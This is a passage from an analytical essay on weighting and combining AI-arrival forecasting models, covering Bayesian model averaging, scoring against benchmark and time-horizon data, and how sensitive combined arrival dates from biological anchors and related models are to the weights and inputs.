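After correcting for copies and adding a catch-all, a forecaster still has to divide the remaining weight among the models. BMA and stacking both set weights from past outcomes, and the influenza teams had seven seasons of them. There are no past arrivals of advanced AI to use, and the forecast will no longer be needed once the first one happens.

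### What non-arrival teaches

So far, we know only that the milestone hasn't been reached. Suppose one model gave a 10% probability of arrival by now and another gave 2%. Their probabilities of non-arrival were 90% and 98%, so BMA changes equal weights to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.98) = 0.48 and 0.52. In general, it multiplies each weight by 1 − F_k(now), where F_k is model k's cumulative probability of arrival, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Davidson did the same arithmetic with his update rules.

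This evidence stays weak until an early model has used up most of its probability. For Models A and B, starting from equal weights:

| No arrival by | Probability A gave to this | Probability B gave to this | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 93% | over 99.9% | 48% |
| 2030 | 69% | 99.9% | 41% |
| 2032 | 50% | 99.7% | 33% |
| 2036 | 16% | 99% | 14% |
| 2040 | 2% | 98% | 2% |

Non-arrival also rules out the past years in each model's own forecast, and at first this matters more than its effect on the weights. If the event has not arrived before 2026, the equal mixture's chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 15.5% to 12.6%, mostly because Model A's own forecast changes.

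The published models are even harder to separate this way. Biological anchors gave TAI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030 and semi-informative priors gave it 6%, so if it has not arrived by then, equal weights would shift only to 49.5% and 50.5%. If it has not arrived by 2050, biological anchors would still have a weight of 37%. A forecaster should count only the years since the weights were set, because weights chosen in 2023 already reflect the absence of TAI up to then.

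Stacking handles the same evidence worse. If the model that gave 10% has weight w, the combined forecast scores log(0.90w + 0.98(1 − w)), which is highest at w = 0, so the second model gets all the weight. A model that predicted "never" would score higher than both. Until the milestone arrives, evidence of this kind can only favour models that predict later dates.

### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters therefore check a model's predictions of quantities that can be measured before the event, such as compute growth, algorithmic progress, benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue. New figures for these come out every few months, and a model that gets them badly wrong is probably flawed.

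The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the group's own scenario against events. The method is to write down a detailed trajectory, later measure how fast reality is moving compared with it, and then stretch or shrink the remaining dates. The group found that its quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The individual results vary a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario had predicted for June. Compute growth was mostly on pace, except that the largest single training run had probably not grown since GPT-4.5 in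 February 2025.

The 65% comes from averaging across categories of prediction, which gives 58–66% depending on the method. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of them concern compute. The group prefers to average across categories because it is mainly uncertain about how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and it can track capability directly.

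That choice affects the dates. The scenario has AI automating coding around January 2027, 21 months after the group published it in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027. At 84% the date is May 2027, and at 58% it is April 2028. The group also expects compute and staff to grow more slowly, which moves its own adjusted date to mid-2028. By August the group had dropped some of the older benchmark and compute predictions and put the pace at roughly 70–90%.

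Some of the grades reflect mistakes that have little to do with the speed of progress. Time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the one on its published graph, which contained an error. AI's speed-up of research was well behind schedule, mainly because the group's starting estimate was too high. The group told a reader that its estimate of the speed-up for late 2025 is about what it had originally believed for early 2025.

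The exercise is useful for correcting one forecast, but it can't set a weight. That requires comparing the forecast with another model's predictions for the same quantities. A scenario made of single numbers also has no log score, because it doesn't assign probabilities to the possible values.

### Experts and benchmark progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, has collected probabilities that can be scored. Its 2022 tournament, the XPT, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the AI results that occurred:

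| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the groups were two models that started with equal weights, BMA would multiply the four ratios, 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65, and give the experts 98.5% of the weight. But rapid progress in language models drove all four results. If the four count as only one independent observation, the typical ratio of 2.8 gives the experts 74%. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups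 were about equally accurate. So the weights depend on which questions the forecaster thinks are relevant and how many independent observations they provide.

A newer survey showed the same tendency. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, several years earlier than the median forecast. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the 14% forecast for 2026 corresponds to about two. The experts were too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is little evidence for choosing between models.

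### Measuring what happened

Scoring a model also requires an accurate measurement of the outcome, and for time horizons this has become difficult. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that there are only about 230 tasks in about 80 families, none longer than 30 hours. The 95% intervals often span a factor of two in each direction and can be wider. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

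Errors of this size can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model had predicted a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and another 6 hours. A factor of two either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. METR's main estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes then favours the first model by about 7 to 1. The estimate based only on METR's private tasks, which METR considers an equally reasonable choice, is 7 hours 11 minutes and favours the second model by 2.6 to 1.

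Some predictions can't be graded with these tasks. For example, the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, when set to match the pace of the AI 2027 scenario, implies that by the end of 2026 AI will complete tasks lasting three working weeks with 80% reliability.

Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are also easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. They estimated that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that predicts steady doublings could score well over the easy stretch for reasons that don't apply later.

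### Accurate inputs, wrong threshold

Even perfect measurements might not test the part of a model that determines its date. Suppose two models both predict that effective compute will grow 2.5-fold a year, but one puts the requirement for TAI at 10³⁰ operations and the other at 10³⁵. Their dates are almost 13 years apart. Because both models assign the same probability to any observed growth in compute, BMA leaves their weights unchanged. The first evidence that could distinguish the models is whether TAI arrives once effective compute reaches 10³⁰ operations.

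*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, for example, found Cotra's forecasts of spending and compute prices fairly accurate and her forecast of algorithmic progress far too low, but neither result tests how much compute TAI needs. Benchmarks come closer to the milestone, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the relationship between measurable scores and general intelligence unclear.

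Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a nearly direct test. At the start of 2025, a survey asked 421 people to forecast results on five benchmarks related to AI research and to say when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median forecasts were close for some benchmarks (40% on the FrontierMath mathematics test, against an actual 40.7%) and too low for others (62% on the Cybench security test, against an actual 82%).

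Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average accuracy scores were −0.014 and +0.059, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). One year of results isn't enough to prove that the groups are equally good, but a forecaster who weighted them by accuracy would have changed their initial weights only slightly.

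Epoch AI suggests that benchmark scores may not settle the dispute because Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about what the scores show about progress towards it. Two people could predict every score correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

### When models predict different quantities

Rival models often predict different quantities. Biological anchors implies a path for compute prices, the phase-transitions model concerns the growth of the world economy, and the AI Futures model predicts coding speed-ups. Semi-informative priors makes no prediction about benchmark scores, so a benchmark can't be evidence for or against it.

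Log scores for different quantities aren't comparable, even if every model gives a full distribution, because a density depends on its units and some quantities are easier to predict than others. Stating a time-horizon forecast in minutes instead of hours, for example, divides its density by 60 and lowers its log score by 4.1 without changing the forecast. This doesn't affect comparisons between models that forecast the same quantity, because all their scores fall by the same amount.

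One partial solution is to measure each model's improvement over a simple baseline for the same quantity, such as an extrapolated trend. This removes the units, but a model that beats a weak trend in revenue hasn't necessarily shown more skill than one that ties with a strong trend in compute. The baseline can also be hard to beat. In the institute's 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts did better than simple trend extrapolation.

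The forecaster could instead work out what each model implies for one shared quantity, such as a benchmark score. But to predict a benchmark score from semi-informative priors, they would have to add assumptions that Davidson never made, and the actual score would then test those assumptions.

### Scoring only later data

Where several models do predict the same trend, a forecaster can score them on later data only, as when stacking forecasts of a time series. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe a procedure called leave-future-out validation. The analyst fits each model to the data up to time t, scores its forecast of the next m observations, then moves t forward and repeats. The total score is

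Σ_t log p(y_{t+1}, …, y_{t+m} | y_1, …, y_t).

Leave-one-out scores can greatly overstate how well a model forecasts. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) simulates a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock, and considers forecasts up to ten steps ahead. If the shocks have a variance of 1, predicting a missing value from both its neighbours gives an error variance of about 0.55, while forecasting ten steps ahead gives 4.6, over eight times as large.

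Distance in time also matters when people predict AI capabilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a method in which AI judges estimate a new system's ability by comparing it with older reference systems. For science tasks and systems from early 2026, the prediction error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. A good record at one-year forecasts is therefore weak evidence that forecasts about dates a decade away will be accurate.

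A curve's fit to past data is an even weaker guide. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the two fits minimised different kinds of error, and that data alone can't rule out either shape.

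Their sigmoid was steepest in June 2025. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at that point, which here implies a ceiling of roughly five hours at most. METR's next measurements soon passed that, with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about 7 hours on private tasks. The exponential didn't do well either. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, they would have reached 12 hours only around the start of 2027. Later data thus count against the simple sigmoid, but also suggest that the exponential was too slow. (Ge and colleagues' more complex model, with separate curves for basic and reasoning abilities, could still allow for the rise.)

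A trend also provides few separate tests. METR's series begins with GPT-2 in February 2019 and has only three systems by March 2022. If a forecaster fits the models to those three and then makes forecasts that don't overlap, the record up to March 2026 allows four tests at one year ahead, two at two years ahead and none at ten. Suppose one model gives the observed outcome of each test 1.5 times as much probability as another model does. After two tests the odds are 2.25 to 1, which turns equal weights into 69% and 31%.

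More data points don't always help to set the weights. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same doubling time of 196 days with its old and new task suites, but both trend lines use the same measurements for the first three systems. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the plot because only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which included the leading systems of 2025. A reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier measurements and on similar trends in other data. That is a fair defence of the trend so far, but rival models of AI arrival mostly give similar accounts of the past and differ in how they continue the trend.

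### Follow the scores or keep the judgement?

Some forecasters want intermediate results to guide long-range beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the people who were most accurate on questions such as the programming benchmark and see what they believe about other topics. A score gives everyone the same reason to change their minds, whereas without one people can keep their initial weights however badly their favourite model performs.

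The argument for keeping judged weights is that linking short-range accuracy to the arrival date also takes judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had no significant correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. This result concerns risks, not arrival dates, but it is a reason not to assume that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. A formula based on scores can also hide choices about which quantities to include, as the different averages for AI 2027 show.

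Intermediate scores seem most useful for the parts of a model they test. A forecaster can take the compute forecast from whichever model has predicted compute best, then weight the possible thresholds by judgement, giving reasons. Scores can also show that forecasts are too narrow. In the 2025 survey, respondents' 80% intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the true figure only 58% of the time.

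A forecaster who does want scores to change the weights on whole models can state how likely they think it is that accuracy on the scored questions carries over to the event. For the two groups in the 2022 tournament, the AI results supported a weight of 74% on the experts if they count as one observation. Someone who started at 50% and thinks there is a 30% chance that such accuracy carries over to arrival dates could use 0.3 × 74% + 0.7 × 50% = 57%. Counting all four results as independent would raise this only to 65%. The 30% is a guess, but stating it lets others see how much of the weight comes from the evidence and substitute their own guess.

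## How far do combined arrival dates move when the weights change?

A forecaster choosing between weights of 57% and 65% can check whether the choice matters by comparing the models' probabilities of arrival by a given year. The further apart these are, the more the choice changes the combined probability. Even a small change in that probability can move the median arrival date by many years.

### Moving weight between two models

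Let F_A(y) and F_B(y) be the probabilities that Models A and B give to arrival by year y. With a weight of w on A, the mixture's probability is

F(y) = w F_A(y) + (1 − w) F_B(y).

Moving a share δ of the weight from B to A therefore changes it by

δ [F_A(y) − F_B(y)].

When weight moves from one model to the other, the mixture's probability of arrival by a given date changes by exactly the weight moved times the gap between the two models' probabilities. A gives a 98% probability of arrival by 2040 and B gives 2%, so moving ten points of weight changes the mixture's probability by about 9.5 points. For arrival by 2030 they give 31% and 0.1%, and the same shift changes it by only three points. The gap can't exceed one, so the change can't exceed the weight moved.

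Dates have no such limit. At the median m, F(m) is one half. If extra weight on A raises the curve at m, the median has to move earlier until the curve has fallen by the same amount. The curve falls by the mixture's density f(m) for each year, so for a small shift

change in median ≈ −δ [F_A(m) − F_B(m)] / f(m).

With equal weights, the median is 2040, the gap is 0.95 and the density is 0.0094 per year, so shifting one percentage point of weight moves the median by a year. The same shift moves the median by only 0.2 years when it is near 2036, where the mixture is denser, and by 1.6 years when it is near 2043, where the density is lowest between the peaks. The same formula works for any other quantile, using the gap and the density at that quantile's date.

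For larger shifts, the forecaster has to recalculate the mixture, because the density changes along the way:

| | 60% on A | 50% on A | 40% on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2030 | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Arrival by 2040 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Arrival by 2060 | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% date | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Median | 2036 | 2040 | 2050 |
| 90% date | 2067 | 2068 | 2070 |

Starting from equal weights, the formula gives medians of 2030 and 2050 for the outer columns. The 2050 figure is right, but the 2030 figure is six years too early because the density rises quickly before 2040.

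The median moves by 14 years across the table, the 10% date by about one year and the 90% date by three. Looking only at the medians would therefore exaggerate how much the forecast depends on the weights, especially for someone planning for the earliest plausible dates, which hardly change.

### Eight sets of weights for the same five models

Epoch AI published the weights that each of its eight respondents gave to the five models. The respondents disagreed mostly about how much weight to give biological anchors and semi-informative priors. The probabilities of arrival from those two models differ by 2 percentage points by 2030, 36 by 2050 and 58 by 2100. Moving ten percentage points of weight from one to the other therefore changes the combined probability by 0.2, 3.6 and 5.8 points, respectively.

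The table below applies each respondent's weights to the probabilities published in the review's table. Epoch's own results come from fitted curves and differ slightly from these figures. Rounding in the published weights can also change a figure by about a percentage point.

| Respondent | Weight on biological anchors | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 7% | 41% | 68% |
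| 1 | 0.76 | 7% | 39% | 66% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 7% | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 6% | 28% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 6% | 28% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 7% | 26% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| Average weights | 0.50 | 6% | 29% | 51% |

Three respondents' weights give a median before 2100, and five give one after it. For two of those five, the probability by 2100 is only about one percentage point below 50%. In a mixture of just biological anchors and semi-informative priors, the probability by 2100 reaches 50% when biological anchors has a weight of 0.52, which is very close to the average weight it received. Epoch's combined median of 2089 is therefore sensitive to small changes in the weights. The combined curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year in the second half of the century, and the two main models' probabilities differ by about 50 percentage points,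 so shifting one percentage point of weight between them moves the median by about a year.

Changing the weights has little effect on the combined probability of arrival by 2030. All five models give a probability between 1% and 8%, and no set of weights can take the mixture outside that range. This stability is no reason to trust the combined figure. The five judgement-based forecasts in the same review give between 12% and 29%, and anyone who finds even 12% plausible has to change the models or add another one.

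Weights on the judgement-based forecasts matter much less for 2050, because those forecasts range only from 40% to 63%. Combining them in an ordinary mixture with each respondent's weights gives results from 54% to 59%, compared with 16% to 41% for the models.

Epoch AI warns that its combined dates are sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". It says the judgement-based forecasts are less affected because they vary less and have thinner tails. The published probabilities only partly support the warning. With the average weights, switching from the mixture to the geometric mean of odds lowers the probability of arrival by 2050 from 29% to 24% and leaves the probability by 2100 at 51%. These changes are small compared with the differences between respondents.

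Averaging the models' dates has a larger effect. The average of their 10% dates is 2038, compared with 2032 for Epoch's mixture. The average of their medians can't be earlier than 2102, because three of the models have medians after 2100, and one of those, the insights model, has a median after 3000. The insights model has only 3% of the weight, but it makes the average at least 27 years later than it would be if its median were 2100. In a mixture, it can't change any probability by more than three percentage points.

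### The weights on Cotra's anchors

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the weights on Cotra's six anchors don't determine the model's estimates, even though the anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude. It reports that removing every anchor except the brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

The rough calculation earlier shows why. The cumulative weight passes 50% in 2047, the same year the compute for the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable. But this cancellation applies to the middle of the distribution. Removing the anchors that require less compute must lower the chance of very early arrival, and removing the 10% that Cotra reserved in case all six anchors fail must raise the chance of arrival by 2100.

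Modest changes to the weights can't move her median far, even if they all favour anchors that require less compute. Moving ten percentage points of weight changes the cumulative probability in any year by at most ten points. Since the model's cumulative probability rises by about two points a year between 2030 and 2050, that brings the median forward by no more than six or seven years.

*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changes the weights and several inputs together, which moves the median from about 2052 to 2036 in Hobbhahn's best guess and 2032 in his aggressive version. His best-guess weights include 10% for the lifetime anchor, 24% for the short horizon and 35% for the medium horizon. If we combine his best-guess weights with the dates from the rough calculation, the total probability still passes 50% only in 2047, when the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable.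 Most of the shift to 2036 must therefore come from his other inputs.

Hobbhahn assumed that a transformative model needs about 30 times fewer operations per second than Cotra did. A model of that size also needs less training data, so by Cotra's scaling rule the training compute falls by a factor of about 500. He also assumed that better algorithms halve the requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's 2 to 3.5, and that hardware progress is slightly slower. With these inputs, the rough calculation moves the medium-horizon date from 2047 to 2036, which is also Hobbhahn's median. The exact match is partly luck, but the calculation shows that changing the inputs alone could produce a shift of this size.

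His aggressive weights, by contrast, put 56% on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together. Even with Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the rough calculation would then pass 50% in 2036 instead of 2047. Giving each anchor a single date exaggerates the jump, but the median clearly becomes sensitive to the weights once these two anchors have around half the total.

### Growth in effective compute

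Cotra's forecasts of affordable compute introduced more error than modest changes in the anchor weights would have. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares those forecasts with Epoch's figures for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had assumed 3.6-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency grew about 3-fold a year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold. This accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the annual growth rate, and everything else accounts for a factor of about 1.3.

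Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match the best system of 2012 had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is higher for harder ones.

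Suppose developers need twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than they had in 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of g per year, this takes 12/log₁₀ g years, which is 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. A tenfold error in the requirement changes the date by 1.8 years in the first case and by one year in the second.

Faster growth in compute also makes the anchor weights less important, because it brings the anchors' dates closer together. The central requirements of the short- and long-horizon anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude, a gap that developers would take 13 years to close at the slower rate and 7 years at the faster one. The dates stay this close only while the growth lasts. *Takeoff speeds update*, which applies newer data to a successor of Cotra's model, projects that compute will keep growing at its current pace only until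 around 2030, when the largest companies would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars each. If growth then slowed sharply, the dates of the high-compute and low-compute anchors would again be decades apart.

### Updating Davidson's model

That successor, Davidson's 2023 model published by Open Philanthropy, extends the biological anchors framework by letting AI speed up research as it automates more tasks. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the model's original median as 2043 and reports that John Crox's recalculation with Epoch's growth figures moved it to 2030. The growth rate therefore appears to be the whole explanation.

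*Takeoff speeds update* does the same kind of recalculation in separate steps, which suggest otherwise. It starts from a slightly different date, about 2040, and raises annual growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold. It also lowers the compute required to fully automate the economy from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
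|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement has a larger effect than the faster growth. Cotra's anchors spread their weight over this requirement, and reducing it by almost four orders of magnitude is comparable to moving all the weight from her long-horizon anchor to her medium-horizon one. The requirement therefore matters, even though Cotra's median was stable. The median was stable because most changes to her weights kept the centre of the distribution in roughly the same place.

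The new requirement also rests on weaker evidence than the new growth rate. It assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then adds Davidson's estimate of how much additional effective compute it takes to automate the rest. *Takeoff speeds update* calls the new requirement the more debatable of its two changes. Its scenarios, which also vary how fast growth slows, put full automation between 2026 and about 2035.

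Separately, the two effects bring the date forward by about five and eight years, but together by eleven years instead of thirteen, because each order of magnitude removed from the requirement saves less time when growth is faster.

### Other inputs with the same weights

Pessimistic inputs can move the date just as far in the other direction. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the results of running Cotra's model with superforecasters' views on prices, spending and algorithms. The distribution of compute requirements and the anchor weights behind it stayed the same.

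| Input or result | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest training run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
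| Median | 2050 | about 2090 |

With the weights unchanged, replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' moves the median forty years later. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs give about 2065, and their most conservative give a date after 2100. The largest single cause of the shift is their forecast of slower growth in spending. They also forecast faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, which was closer to what happened but wasn't enough to offset the slower spending growth.

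The comparison isn't exact. For example, the tournament asked for retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get. The spending forecasts also soon proved too low. By 2023, Epoch's estimate for the most expensive training run so far had already passed the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. Their result is therefore a useful test of the model's sensitivity but a poor forecast.

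The Forecasting Research Institute adds that these inputs would matter less if the distribution of requirements were different. If the requirement is low enough, even slow growth in affordable compute is consistent with very early dates.

Cotra's own range is harder to interpret. Her aggressive case has a median of 2040 and a 45% chance of TAI by 2036, while her conservative case has a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036. The cases differ in at least one input besides the weights, since the largest training run of 2025 costs $300 million in the conservative case instead of $1 billion. The fifty-year gap between the medians therefore can't be attributed to the weights alone. Cotra chose the cases as the limits of what she found plausible and gave no probability that the truth lies between them, so the range isn't a confidence interval either.

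Epoch's Direct Approach model resembles Cotra's but, instead of using anchors, estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between compute and performance. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings give a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050. The model also uses newer data for its other inputs, so comparing it with Cotra's doesn't show how much of the earlier date comes from replacing the anchors. The defaults extrapolate past trends and don't represent the overall views of Epoch's staff.

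### When the methods agree

The choice of weights hardly matters for the AI Futures Project's three methods of forecasting when an automated coder will arrive, because they give similar dates. Suppose two of their cumulative probability curves differ by five percentage points at the mixture's median, and the mixture gains three points of probability a month. Moving 20 points of weight from one method to the other would change the probability at that date by one point and the median by about ten days.

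The three authors' final medians still differ by more than two years, because their inputs and manual adjustments affect the medians far more than the weights do.

The table below shows which inputs matter in Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation. The first row uses his central guesses (a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a needed uplift of 20). Each of the other rows changes one input, based on evidence that the AI Futures Project cites.

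| Input changed | New value | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | May 2028 |
| Present uplift | 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| Present uplift | 4 | autumn 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 2 months | spring 2027 |
| Uplift needed | 32 | September 2028 |

One of the reasons the group gave for preferring this method was the uplift needed for an automated coder, and the date is indeed not very sensitive to that value. The date is most sensitive to present uplift, mainly because a value of 1.04 would leave so many doublings to go.

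Some of these inputs should change together, because the present uplift of 4 and both shorter doubling times come from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The 3.5-month figure corrects for one model that was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Anyone who trusts the surveys enough to use an uplift of 4 has reason to use a shorter doubling time too. With an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date becomes May 2027, earlier than either change gives by itself.

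### Reporting how much the weights matter

Readers can't see any of this in a single combined curve. The most useful addition is a table of each model's probabilities for several years, including the chance that the milestone never comes. Readers who disagree with the weights can then calculate their own mixture, because each probability in the mixture is a weighted average of the models' probabilities. Epoch's table made this possible for all eight respondents. Models that share uncertain inputs need a little more care, because anyone who changes a shared input has to recalculate every curve that uses it.

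The next step is to give a range over plausible weights. If each weight has a lower and an upper limit, the highest possible probability for a given year is easy to find:

1. Give every model its lowest allowed weight.
2. Give as much of the remaining weight as possible to the model with the highest probability for that year.
3. Continue with the second-highest model, and so on, until the weights sum to one.

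Starting with the lowest probability instead gives the bottom of the range. For Epoch's models, the limits could be the lowest and highest weights any respondent chose. The probability by 2050 then runs from 15% to 41%, a range barely wider than that among the respondents. The range for 2030 is only a few percentage points wide.

The same calculation gives a range for the median. The earliest possible median is the year the highest possible probability reaches 50%, and the latest is the year the lowest does. If the lowest never reaches 50%, the report should state that some plausible weights give no median. It may also help to state the weight at which a conclusion changes, such as the weight of 0.52 on biological anchors that brings the median into this century.

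The limits on the weights are judgements. A range from 40% to 60% may reflect only a forecaster's reluctance to consider extreme weights, and it will look reassuringly narrow. Giving each model all the weight in turn shows the widest range of dates the listed models allow, but it doesn't account for models missing from the list.

Changes to inputs should go in a separate table, with the weights held fixed. Each row should change one input to a defensible value, and a few more rows should change linked inputs together. Cotra let readers experiment with her inputs and said which ones mattered most. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that her model still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Karnofsky had already said that the many uncertain estimates made the method less reliable. A sensitivity table, like distributions over the inputs, helps only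 if it covers a wide enough range of values.

### Being unsure about the weights

A forecaster who is unsure about the weights may want to include that uncertainty in the forecast, for example by drawing a new set of weights in each run of a simulation. For the date of a single event, this has no effect. Let W_k be the uncertain weight on model k. If learning the weights would not change any model's own curve, then

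P(T ≤ y) = E[Σ W_k F_k(y)] = Σ E[W_k] F_k(y).

When the weights are uncertain, the combined forecast depends only on their averages. If the weight on Model A is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, the forecast is the same as with a weight of 50%. Its median is 2040, whereas the midpoint of the medians at 40% and 60% is 2043.

The mixture already includes uncertainty about the weights. A weight of 50% means that the forecaster doesn't know which model's distribution to draw the date from, and doubt about whether the weight should be 40% or 60% is part of the same uncertainty. Widening the forecast to cover every date between 2036 and 2050 would count it twice. The range over weights still shows how far the forecast would move if readers or the forecaster settled on different weights.

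Averaging the eight Epoch respondents' probabilities for 2050 gives 30%, the same result as averaging their weights and then mixing the models. The combined forecast depends only on their average weights, so their disagreement about the weights doesn't widen it.

Uncertainty about the weights does matter for repeated events. Take the two models that give an event an 80% and a 20% chance, and suppose the forecaster thinks one of them deserves all the weight but has no idea which. The event has a 50% chance of happening on the first trial, the same as with a fixed weight of one half. But the chance that it happens on both of the first two trials is (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 34%, compared with 25% if every trial has an independent 50% chance. A forecaster with uncertain weights can therefore learn about the second outcome from the first.
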